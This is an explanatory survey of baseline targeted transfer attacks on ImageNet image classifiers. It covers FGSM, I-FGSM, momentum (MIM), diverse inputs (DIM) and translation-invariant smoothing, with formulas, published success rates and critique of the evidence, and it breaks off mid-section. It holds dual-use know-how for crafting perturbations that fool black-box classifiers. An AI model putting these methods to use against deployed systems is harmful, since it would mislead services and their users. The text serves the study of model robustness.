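# Baseline attacks for targeted transfer: MIM, DIM, FDA, GAP and CDA

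## Targeted transfer attacks and how success is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In most research on attacking such networks, the list comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same altered picture.

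An attacker can use that. Suppose a company keeps its classifier on its own servers, where nobody outside can read the weights. The attacker takes some other network that anyone can download, works out a change that fools it, and submits the altered picture to the company. Researchers call the network in the attacker's hands the surrogate, or source model, and the network under attack the victim. If any wrong answer will do, the attack is untargeted. If the attacker has picked the wrong answer in advance, it is targeted, and the picked label is the target class. (Some papers, such as Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call the victim the "target model", which has nothing to do with the target class.)

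### What the attacker changes, and by how much

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. To say how far a picture $x$ is from the target class $t$, most attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which here is just the negative log-probability of that class: $J(x,t) = -\log p_t(x)$. If the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9. At a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1. Training lowers a loss like this by adjusting the weights. A targeted attack leaves the weights alone and lowers it by adjusting the picture.

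A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255, and the perturbation budget ε is the most that an attack may change any one of them. With the usual ε of 16, a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116, a shift of up to about 6% of the full range in either direction. Papers that rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 write the same limit as 16/255. The limit applies to the largest single change (the $L_\infty$ norm), so an attack may change every number in the image by the full 16 at once. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

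Changing each input by at most 16 can be enough to make a classifier label a dog as an aeroplane. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that small changes add up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. Moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each change is fixed. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs.

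### FGSM and I-FGSM

The same reasoning gives the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. One backward pass through the surrogate yields the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture: for each pixel value, whether raising it a little would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. FGSM throws away the steepness and keeps the sign. In the targeted version,

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,t)\big).$$

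The minus sign is there because the attacker wants to lower the loss for the target class. The original 2014 version was untargeted. It used the true label $y$ instead of $t$ and a plus sign instead of a minus, which pushed the image away from the correct answer. In both versions, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains, the method decides whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, then changes all the pixels at once. The method was designed for speed rather than for the best possible result.

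One big step assumes that the gradient at the original picture still holds 16 units away, which for a deep network it often doesn't. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and computed a fresh gradient at each. This is the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM, also called the basic iterative method. Targeted, it reads

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_n - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_n,t)\big)\big\},$$

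where α is the step size. They used α = 1 and, by their rule for the number of steps, 20 steps when ε is 16.

The clipping keeps the sum of all those steps legal. For each pixel value it computes

$$\min\{255,\; x+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\epsilon,\; x'\}\},$$

which pulls any value that has strayed too far back to the nearest permitted one. A pixel that began at 100 and has drifted to 119 goes back to 116. A pixel that began at 250 may fall to 234 but can rise only to 255, since no brighter value exists. Note that the clip measures from the original picture and not from the previous step, so extra steps never buy extra distortion. They only let the attack search the permitted region more thoroughly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a name that turns up in many results tables, is in this literature the same procedure begun from a random point inside the region.

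Nearly every iterative attack that later papers use as a baseline modifies this loop. MIM, for instance, adds momentum to the gradient steps.

### One class in a thousand

Targeted I-FGSM works almost every time on the surrogate itself if it runs long enough, but getting a victim model to output the same target label is harder. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the victim outputs any of the 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack needs one particular label. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes an untargeted attack as a targeted attack on whichever label is easiest. A targeted attacker can't choose the easiest label, and the target class may be far from the image's original class. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) notes that it is harder to turn a cat into an aeroplane than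 into a dog.

*Everywhere Attack* (2025) lists vanishing gradients during optimization and a "restoring effect" as more specific obstacles. Some later attacks counter the restoring effect by pushing the image away from its original class as well as towards the target class.

A contest that Google Brain ran at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017 gave an early public measure of the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks. Entrants submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Attackers could not probe the defences beforehand. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best untargeted attack succeeded 78% of the time and the best targeted attack 40%. Every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defence. Even the 40% probably overstates how well targeted attacks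 transfer, because the winning team wrote that it had observed no targeted transfer at all. It had instead aimed at several commonly used networks, presumably in the hope that defenders had built on them.

### The 2016 study by Liu and colleagues

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) were the first to test whether target labels carry over between ImageNet-sized networks. They used three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They selected 100 ImageNet validation images that all five networks classified correctly, and for each they picked by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one. They then optimized each image for 100 steps with the Adam optimizer and measured the matching rate, which is the share of these images that another network gave the target label.

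When each of the five networks served as the surrogate in turn, the targeted success rate was 100% on the surrogate and 0 to 4% on the other four. Untargeted adversarial images made in much the same way fooled other networks 61 to 95% of the time. Counting a success whenever the target was among the victim's top five labels raised the best targeted transfer rate only to 11%. Targeted one-step gradient attacks succeeded about 1% of the time even on the surrogate.

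A tight distortion budget does not explain the low transfer rates. Liu and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square of the pixel changes, and theirs was about 23, while the later norm of ε = 16 caps this figure at 16. When they raised it to about 31, targeted success rates on other networks stayed between 0 and 5%.

Attacking several surrogates at once did help. The attack averaged the output probabilities of four networks and minimized the cross-entropy between that average and the target label. It was then tested on a fifth network.

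| Victim | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The four-surrogate pictures also had a distortion of about 31, but the single-surrogate test at that level rules out distortion as the cause. Similarity between the surrogates and the victim is harder to rule out. Whenever the victim was a ResNet, two other ResNets were among the surrogates, and the two victims with no surrogate from their own family had the lowest rates. The approach still worked on some pictures sent to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose network and training data were unknown to the researchers. Clarifai returned something close to the target label for 18% of the ensemble pictures, against 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone. Its list of labels differs from ImageNet's, so the researchers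 had to judge which labels were close.

To explain these results, Liu and colleagues compared the gradients that different networks produce for the same image. The gradients were nearly orthogonal, with average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04, so a small step down one network's gradient barely changes another network's loss. They also mapped the labels that five networks assign on flat slices of image space around one photograph of an anemone fish. On every network the correct label covered only a limited region around the original, and the boundaries of these regions nearly coincided. A perturbation large enough to leave the region on one network would therefore leave it on the others too, which would explain why untargeted attacks transfer so well. Farther out, the labels differed between networks, and no slice contained more than 21 of the 1,000 classes, so a target class chosen in advance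 would usually be absent.

On a slice pointing towards an ensemble's target, the regions for the target label lined up across the four surrogates, and the network left out of the ensemble had a smaller region in almost the same place. All this comes from slices around a single photograph, and Liu and colleagues offer it as a partial explanation, which fits the numbers.

### Counting hits

The measure in most later work is the matching rate under another name. The targeted success rate is the share of altered pictures that the victim assigns to the target class,

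$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[v(x'_k) = t_k\big],$$

where $v$ is the victim and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

Some papers measure success only over the pictures that had already fooled the surrogate. Gu and colleagues define their fooling rate this way, and *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports a "targeted transfer rate" of this kind next to the plain rate, which counts all pictures. If an attack hits the target on the surrogate for 500 pictures out of 1,000, and 100 of those and no others hit it on the victim, the plain rate is 10% and the targeted transfer rate is 20%. The two rates are nearly equal for an attack that nearly always succeeds on its surrogate, but the targeted transfer rate is much higher for one that often fails there.

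Most published results come from two sets of pictures. The smaller comes from the 2017 contest, whose organisers collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a trained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 for development and held back another 5,000 for the final. The 1,000 became the "ImageNet-compatible" set, in which each picture has a true label and an assigned target label. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) still use it for their benchmark of transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for judging attacks with human viewers, leaves it out partly because some of its pictures have watermarks or look altered before any attack. Its size probably matters more for comparing success rates, because at a true rate of 30%, chance alone can move a result on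 1,000 pictures by almost three percentage points either way.

The larger set is the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 images, 50 per class. Naseer and colleagues use ten target classes. For each target, they alter all 49,950 images outside that class, then average the success rate over the ten targets. This suits attacks that train a separate generator network for each target class, since the 1,000-image set has many assigned targets and would require many generators. However, the average depends on only ten classes, and some may be easier to hit than others, so a score on one set does not predict the score on the other.

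The larger test confirmed the earlier finding. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε at 16, PGD made ResNet-50 itself predict the target class for 94% of images, but it succeeded on only 0.9% to 1.9% of images on four other networks.

### What a baseline is for

A success rate is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the surrogate, the victim, ε, the test set and the number of steps. Researchers who propose an attack therefore run older attacks, called baselines, under the same conditions and report the difference. In the 2017 contest, the organisers supplied I-FGSM with 20 steps as the baseline for the targeted track. It scored 0.20, and the winner scored twice that, 0.40. Such a comparison is reliable only if the older method is run carefully, and the researchers who run it usually have a new method to promote. Wang and colleagues warn that inadequate baselines can lead to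 inaccurate conclusions, and they give targeted attacks 300 steps and untargeted ones 10. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) supports the longer runs for targeted attacks. It found that simple targeted attacks had performed far below their potential because researchers usually stopped them after a few steps.

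## MIM: adding momentum to the gradient steps

I-FGSM uses only the current gradient at each step. If the gradient for some pixel value changes sign between two steps, the second step undoes the first. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) instead kept a running sum of the gradients and moved the picture along that sum. People have long used the same technique to train neural networks. It is called momentum because earlier steps carry the search through small dips and bumps, like a rolling ball. The attack is named the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), which many later papers shorten to MIM.

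### The algorithm

The attacker chooses the perturbation budget ε, the number of steps $T$ and a decay factor μ. The step size α is ε/T, which is 1.6 when ε is 16 and $T$ is 10. Since $T$ steps of that size add up to at most ε, the image can't leave the permitted region, and the attacker only has to clip pixel values to between 0 and 255.

The running sum starts at $g_0 = 0$ and the picture at $x_0 = x$. Each step of the targeted attack then computes

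$$g_{n+1} = \mu\, g_n + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_n,t)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_n,t)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{n+1}).$$

At each step, the attack takes the surrogate's gradient at the current image, divides it by its $L_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), and adds the result to μ times the previous running sum $g$. It then moves each pixel value by α against the sign of its entry in the new $g$. The untargeted version uses the true label and adds the step instead of subtracting it. If μ is 0, the attack is the same as I-FGSM, and if μ is 1, $g$ is the sum of all the normalized gradients so far.

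(The targeted formula in the paper has a misprint. Its numerator is the loss $J$ where the gradient of $J$ is meant. Taken literally, it would add the same number to the entry of every pixel, whatever the picture looked like.)

Suppose a picture has only two pixel values, the first normalized gradient is (0.6, −0.4), the second is (−0.2, −0.8), and μ is 1. After two steps the sum is (0.4, −1.2). The first pixel's gradient has changed sign, but its sum is still positive, so MIM lowers that pixel a second time. With α at 1.6, MIM has changed the two pixels by −3.2 and +3.2. I-FGSM would have lowered the first pixel and then raised it, for total changes of 0 and +3.2.

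Dividing by the norm matters because gradients vary a lot in size between steps. If the second gradient had entered the sum at ten times its normalized size, as (−2, −8), it would have outweighed the first, and the update to the first pixel would have reversed direction. Dong and colleagues note that other norms would also work.

The decay factor μ sets how much old gradients count. A gradient from $k$ steps ago has weight $\mu^k$, so in the example the first pixel keeps its direction only if μ is above one third. Values above 1 give the oldest gradients the most weight. At μ = 2, the first gradient of a ten-step run has weight 512, and the other nine together have 511. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 on Inception-v3, and success on the other networks rose to a single peak at about 1. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, found a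 similar result with VGG-16 as the surrogate, where 1.0 and 1.2 worked best.

### Untargeted results

The main experiments were untargeted. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven of their test networks classified correctly, and set ε to 16, μ to 1 and the number of steps to 10. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the victim, one-step FGSM succeeded on 28.2% of images, I-FGSM on 22.8% and MIM on 48.8%. Against ResNet-152, the rates were 25.3%, 16.2% and 35.6%.

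Of the three attacks, I-FGSM does best only against its own surrogate, where it ties with MIM at 100%. Dong and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting. I-FGSM follows the surrogate's gradient so closely that the result depends on details no other network shares, whereas FGSM "underfits" the surrogate because it takes only one crude step. When they increased the number of steps from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success on other networks gradually fell, while MIM's stayed high.

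Three of the seven networks were defended by ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on several networks to the training images. MIM did poorly against these three, with a success rate of at most 15.2% for examples made on Inception-v3, but I-FGSM did even worse.

### Averaging the logits of several surrogates

Liu and colleagues had attacked several surrogates at once by averaging their output probabilities. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits instead,

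$$l(x) = \sum_{k} w_k\, l_k(x),$$

with weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, and computed one softmax and one cross-entropy loss from the result. They compared this with averaging the probabilities and with averaging the separate losses. Each test attacked three networks and tried the pictures on a fourth. Averaging logits gave the highest success on the fourth network in all twelve comparisons, which covered FGSM, I-FGSM and MIM. For MIM, its lead over averaged probabilities was between 2.6 and 4.6 percentage points.

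The paper explains briefly that logits preserve the logarithmic relationships between the predictions. This could refer to the fact that, with equal weights, the softmax of averaged logits is a geometric mean of the networks' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. A network that gives the target class almost no probability lowers a geometric mean far more than an ordinary average, so the attack has to account for that network. This can't be the whole reason, though, because averaging the losses penalizes such a network in the same way, yet it usually did slightly worse than averaging probabilities.

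Momentum combined with logit averaging made a strong untargeted attack. Images made using Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 87.9% of the time. With six surrogates and 20 steps, MIM also fooled the held-out adversarially trained networks 23.3% to 40.3% of the time.

### The targeted results, at three times the usual budget

The targeted results are in the paper's appendix. Dong and colleagues, citing Liu and colleagues, assumed that targeted transfer from a single ImageNet network was impossible, so they tested only ensembles, using six networks as surrogates and the seventh as the victim. They ran 20 steps with μ at 1 and raised ε to 48, three times the usual limit of 16. At 48, a pixel value of 100 can become anything from 52 to 148. The appendix gives no targeted rates for an ε of 16.

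| Held-out victim | I-FGSM | MIM |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| Inception-v4 | 7.0% | 15.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 7.3% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.3% | 11.4% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained (3-network ensemble) | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained (4-network ensemble) | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 0.1% | 0.2% |

On the six surrogates, both iterative attacks hit the target more than 99% of the time. Momentum roughly doubled or tripled a low success rate on normally trained victims but barely changed it on the adversarially trained ones, which Dong and colleagues left as an open problem. When they capped the root mean square of the changes at 48 instead of capping the largest change, MIM's rates on the normal networks rose to between 17.4% and 21.8%. Its lead over the version without momentum shrank from 8 or 9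 percentage points to between 3 and 8.

These victims were also fairly similar to the surrogates. When Inception-v3 was the victim, two of the six surrogates were adversarially trained networks with the same architecture. ResNet-152, the only one of the seven networks outside the Inception family, was the hardest normally trained victim to attack.

### Winning the 2017 contest without transfer

Dong and colleagues' team won both attack tracks of the NIPS 2017 contest, which did much to make MIM a standard baseline. Their targeted entry scored 0.402 against the runner-up's 0.369, in a field of 65. It differed somewhat from the published algorithm. According to the contest report by Kurakin and colleagues, the team divided each gradient by its standard deviation, rounded the entries of the running sum to whole numbers and clipped them to the range −2 to 2. A pixel value could therefore stay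 the same or move by one or two steps, whereas the sign function moves practically every pixel value by exactly one.

The choice of surrogates probably mattered more. The organisers drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 for each batch of 100 images, and every entry had 500 seconds per batch. When ε was below 8, the team attacked only two networks, for 40 steps. Otherwise it attacked five, for 20 steps. It gave the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 a large weight in both cases (two thirds and 4/11, respectively). That network was public, and the organisers' best baseline defence and many contestants used it. The runner-up in the defence track put random resizing and padding in front of it, and another contestant, whose code and notes are titled *kaggle nips 2017 adversarial attack*, based a 23rd-placed defence on it.

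The winners had seen no targeted transfer in their own tests, and other entries showed little, according to the notes to their code, which dongyp13 published as *Targeted-Adversarial-Attack*. The notes suggest that with 1,000 classes, the boundary between any two may differ from one network to the next.

CAAD 2018, a follow-up contest held the next year, had nearly the same rules but fixed ε at 32 and allowed far less computing time per image. In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) describe the entries that won both of its attack tracks. They report that none of the targeted entries in the earlier contest had transferred. To see whether the 2017 winner had just run out of time, they gave it 1,000 steps instead of 20. It then hit the target for 100% of images on Inception-v3 and 96.4% on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, both of which were among its surrogates. On NASNet,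 a normally trained network that was not a surrogate, it hit the target for only 0.52%.

More strikingly, the success rate fell from 96.4% to 0.84% against the 2017 runner-up defence, which is the same Inception-ResNet-v2 with random resizing and padding applied to the picture first. A perturbation that fails after a small resize even on its own surrogate has little chance of working on a different network. The drop also suggests that the winner's score of 0.40 came mostly from defences that used the expected networks with little alteration.

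The 0.52% rate is far below the 11 to 18% in Dong and colleagues' appendix, but the experiments differed in several ways that would lower it. The appendix experiments allowed a larger change, 48, and when the victim was normally trained, at least three of the six surrogates were too. The contest ensemble had only one normally trained network, Inception-v3, and four adversarially trained ones. NASNet's design also came from an automated search and isn't closely related to any of them. No experiment separates the effects of these differences.

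At ε = 32, Sharma and colleagues raised the targeted transfer rate on NASNet from 0.12% to 29.6% in only ten steps by blurring each gradient with a Gaussian filter before using it. Randomly resizing the image before computing each gradient, the idea behind DIM, also worked when they ran the attack for at least 100 steps. They had no explanation for why blurring was so effective. In *kaggle nips 2017 adversarial attack*, a contestant had already tried blurring at smaller budgets and found that it sometimes made the attack worse.

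### Does momentum escape poor optima?

Dong and colleagues explain momentum's benefit by the shape of the surrogate's loss. Networks share most of their decision boundaries around a picture, but each also has small regions where it gives a wrong label that no other network gives. They argue that I-FGSM moves the picture into the nearest of these regions and leaves it there, while momentum carries the picture past it.

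Their evidence is that the cosine similarity between successive updates on Inception-v3, averaged over 1,000 images, was higher for MIM than for I-FGSM. This was more or less guaranteed, because at μ = 1 each running sum contains the whole of the previous one. Even if ten gradients of equal length were all at right angles to each other, the cosine between the sum after nine steps and the sum after ten would be $\sqrt{9/10}$, about 0.95. The test confirms that momentum steadies the updates, but it doesn't show whether that is why the images transfer. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports that the gradients have a cosine similarity near zero until momentum has built up, so the early steps are close to random. Its method runs a few trial steps first, then restarts from the original image with the momentum it has built up. In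 Zhang and colleagues' tests, this raised MIM's average untargeted success from 55.6% to 60.7%.

Dong and colleagues also mention another explanation: steadier updates make the overall change bigger. Both attacks have the same limit ε, but I-FGSM's steps partly cancel each other. If the signs of ten steps of size 1.6 were independent and random, the root-mean-square change would be 1.6 × √10, or about 5, while steps that all had the same sign would give the full 16.

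Recent measurements in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) fit this rather well. In untargeted attacks from ResNet-34 with ε at 8, I-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 20.6% of images and MIM on 36.8%. The Fréchet Inception distance was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MIM. This distance compares the statistics of altered and original pictures, and is higher when the alteration is more noticeable. So MIM changed the images considerably more visibly at the same ε. This doesn't prove that the greater distortion caused the higher success rate, but it does show that attacks compared at equal ε can differ in distortion.

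The same paper offers a more direct test of the claim about optima, because it replaces MIM's sign function with an optimizer that has better convergence properties. Sign steps of a fixed size may never converge, even on a simple problem. Suppose the loss is lowest when a pixel has risen by 4.5, and each step is 1. I-FGSM raises the pixel by 4 in total, and then alternates between 5 and 4 indefinitely. Tao and colleagues divide the running sum by a moving average of its past size, so that each pixel gets its own step length, and they shrink the steps over time. They prove that this version converges when the loss is concave (their attack is untargeted, so it maximizes the loss). The proof does not apply to poor optima, because a concave function has none.

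In the experiment, the new optimizer improved the surrogate's loss faster than MIM did. If bad optimization were what kept pictures from transferring, this should have helped a lot, but success on Inception-v3 rose by 1.6 points, from 36.8% to 38.4%. Adding momentum to I-FGSM had raised it by 16.2 points. Tao and colleagues say that transfer depends on more than how well an attack solves its optimization problem.

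Much of momentum's lead also disappears if I-FGSM stops early. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, attacked Inception-v3 from ResNet-50 with ε back at 16. I-FGSM did best with two steps, at 37.1%, and had dropped to 15.5% by 20 steps. MIM with its usual ten steps got 36.3%. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in a larger test of 10,000 images, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. At ten steps MIM led I-FGSM by 55.6% to 36.1%, but with each attack at its own best setting the lead was only 56.7% to 51.6%. In the standard untargeted comparison, then, momentum mostly prevents the damage that extra steps do to I-FGSM. That fits Dong and colleagues' overfitting explanation, but it fits the size explanation equally well, because two steps of 8 leave less room for cancelling than ten steps of 1.6.

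Tao and colleagues attribute the damage to step sizes that never shrink, and report that it eventually occurs with MIM too. When they let each pixel's step multiplier fall but never rise, MIM's rate on Inception-v3 rose from 36.3% to 41.3%. They also searched for a base step two to four times MIM's, so the shrinking steps may not explain the whole gain.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) offers another interpretation of momentum. I-FGSM uses only the gradient at the current picture, while MIM adds up gradients taken at a different picture in each step. Averaging over several points should keep what their gradients have in common and reduce what is specific to each. The paper's attack therefore samples extra points around the current picture at every step and adds their gradients too. Zhang and colleagues measured 65.0% for this attack and 55.6% for MIM,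 which supports the averaging idea, though the extra samples also make each step require many times more computation.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from untargeted attacks, and it applies only partly to targeted ones. Stopping I-FGSM after a step or two doesn't help a targeted attacker, because even the surrogate doesn't output the target class yet. In Dong and colleagues' appendix, one-step FGSM hit the target for at most 0.5% of images, even on the networks it attacked directly.

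Steady updates may be a disadvantage in long targeted runs. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020) describes a defect it calls "noise curing", in which the gradient shrinks as the attack goes on and successive updates become too similar. MIM divides the gradient by its norm, which should cancel the shrinkage, so the mechanism isn't entirely clear. But Dong and colleagues saw this same steadiness as an advantage of momentum, and in later tests with hundreds of steps, momentum alone barely helped targeted transfer.

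## DIM: random resizing and padding of the input

Momentum changes how an attack uses the surrogate's gradients, but the attack still computes them at the current picture. The diverse-inputs method, or DIM, often computes them at a resized and shifted copy instead. The idea came from the random resizing and padding defence that several of DIM's inventors had built, which came second in the NIPS 2017 contest. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, moved the same operation into the attack, so that the perturbation has to work on the altered copies too.

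### One step of the attack

The paper's images are 299 by 299 pixels. At each step, with probability $p$, the attack resizes the current image to a random size from 299 to 329 pixels a side, then pads it with zeros to 330 by 330. A 310 by 310 copy, for example, gets 20 extra rows and 20 extra columns, which the attack divides at random between top and bottom and between left and right. With probability $1-p$, the attack uses the image unchanged. Xie and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5 in most experiments. They also tried rotating and flipping, but resizing with padding transferred best.

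If $T(x;p)$ stands for this random operation, a targeted step is

$$g_{n+1} = \mu\, g_n + \frac{\nabla_x J(T(x_n;p),t)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(T(x_n;p),t)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_n - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{n+1})\big\}.$$

Apart from $T$, this is MIM.

The surrogate sees the enlarged copy, but the attack needs a gradient for the pixels of the original-sized picture. Once the attack has drawn a size and a position, resizing and padding amount to multiplying the picture by a fixed matrix $A$. Each pixel of the copy is either a weighted average of a few pixels of the picture or a zero in the border. By the chain rule,

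$$\nabla_x J(Ax,t) = A^{\top}\, \nabla_u J(u,t)\big|_{u=Ax}.$$

Suppose a pixel in the copy equals 0.75 times pixel $a$ plus 0.25 times pixel $b$, and the surrogate's gradient at that pixel is 4. That gradient contributes 3 to the gradient for $a$ and 1 to the gradient for $b$. The zeros in the border don't depend on the picture, so their gradients contribute nothing. The resulting gradient is the same size as the original picture, so the attack can add it to the running sum and discard the copy.

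### DI²-FGSM, M-DI²-FGSM and DIM

Xie and colleagues tested the operation without momentum by adding it to I-FGSM, which gives DI²-FGSM, and with momentum by adding it to MIM, which gives M-DI²-FGSM. In results tables, "DIM" normally means the version with momentum, as in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Setting $p$ to 0 turns M-DI²-FGSM into MIM, and setting μ to 0 turns it into DI²-FGSM.

Papers use the label "DI-FGSM" for different attacks. Zhao and colleagues use it for the version without momentum. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) uses it for a version that becomes MIM when $p$ is 0, which means it has momentum. "DI" alone usually means just the resizing and padding, which can be added to almost any attack.

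Jiang and Chen's main version shrinks the image to 90–100% of its original size and then pads it back to that size, whereas the 2018 version only enlarges the image.

### The original results, all untargeted

Xie and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. They used 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven of their networks, the same seven as in the MIM paper, classified correctly. They set ε to 15, the step size to 1, μ to 1 and the number of steps to about 19. In one set of tests they attacked a single normally trained network. In another they attacked six networks together by averaging their logits, then tested the resulting images on the seventh.

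| Attack | Inception-v3 → Inception-v4 | Inception-v3 → adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | Six others → Inception-v4 | Six others → adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.4% | 8.8% |
| DI²-FGSM | 35.5% | 2.8% | 67.9% | 30.4% |
| MIM | 36.6% | 4.7% | 65.9% | 15.8% |
| M-DI²-FGSM | 63.9% | 7.0% | 80.6% | 39.4% |

For transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, random resizing and momentum each raised I-FGSM's success rate by about 21 percentage points, and together they raised it by 49. From ResNet-152 to Inception-v3, resizing added 33 points, momentum added 29, and the two together added 58. The gains are roughly additive, which fits the paper's explanation that momentum and diverse inputs help in different ways. Resizing also raised the success rate of the optimization-based attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of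 Neural Networks*, which takes no sign steps, from 11.4% to 33.0% for transfer from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3.

Every method did poorly against an adversarially trained victim when the attack used a single normally trained surrogate. Attacks using six surrogates did much better, and with those six, resizing alone succeeded about twice as often as momentum alone. But two of the six were also adversarially trained, so the attack already had access to models somewhat like the victim.

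Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 increased success on the held-out network and reduced it on the surrogates. Even a small $p$ greatly increased success on the held-out network, with only a small loss on the surrogates. Xie and colleagues recommend setting $p$ to 1 when the victim is unlike any known network, and to a moderate value when it may be one of the surrogates. At $p$ = 0.5, adding random resizing and padding to MIM lowered average success on the six surrogates from about 97% to 92%.

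As the number of steps increased from 15 to 31, DI²-FGSM's success on held-out networks kept rising, and its gap to M-DI²-FGSM, the version with momentum, shrank. Against adversarially trained networks, however, the extra steps did not help M-DI²-FGSM.

The paper's best-known figure, 73.0%, comes from a reconstruction of the NIPS 2017 contest. Xie and colleagues attacked eight surrogates at once for ten steps, with $p$ set to 0.4 and ε drawn from 4, 8, 12 and 16. They tested the resulting images on the top three defences and three of the organisers' baselines.

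| Victim | MIM | M-DI²-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| First place: denoising network | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Second place: random resizing and padding | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| Third place: several image transformations | 46.6% | 64.4% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 95.4% | 92.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| Average | 66.4% | 73.0% |

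The last three victims were among the eight surrogates, so half of this average doesn't measure transfer. MIM averaged 35.7% on the three contest defences alone and M-DI²-FGSM 51.4%, a lead of almost 16 points instead of 6.6. The largest gain, 24 points, came against the inventors' own earlier defence. The network behind that defence was one of the surrogates, so M-DI²-FGSM's adversarial examples had been crafted on nearly the same model. The gain was 5 points against the winning denoiser, where DI²-FGSM did better without momentum, at 22.7%.

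### Translation-invariant smoothing

Many later papers combine DIM with translation-invariant smoothing (TI) and list the combination as DIM-TI, TI-DIM or TMDI. Four of the people who had devised MIM introduced TI in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019). They wanted to fool defended networks using normally trained surrogates. Heat maps showed that the defended networks relied on different parts of a picture than the surrogates did, so the team looked for perturbations less closely tied to the parts that matter to the surrogate.

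Their solution was to attack many shifted copies of the picture at once. For a targeted attack, this means minimizing

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x'),t),$$

where $T_{ij}$ shifts the picture by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other, and the weights $w_{ij}$ are smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to 7 pixels either way, each step would need 15 × 15 = 225 gradients. Dong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the surrogate's gradient at a shifted copy is nearly the same as at the original. The attack then computes one gradient, moves it back by each of the shifts and takes the weighted average:

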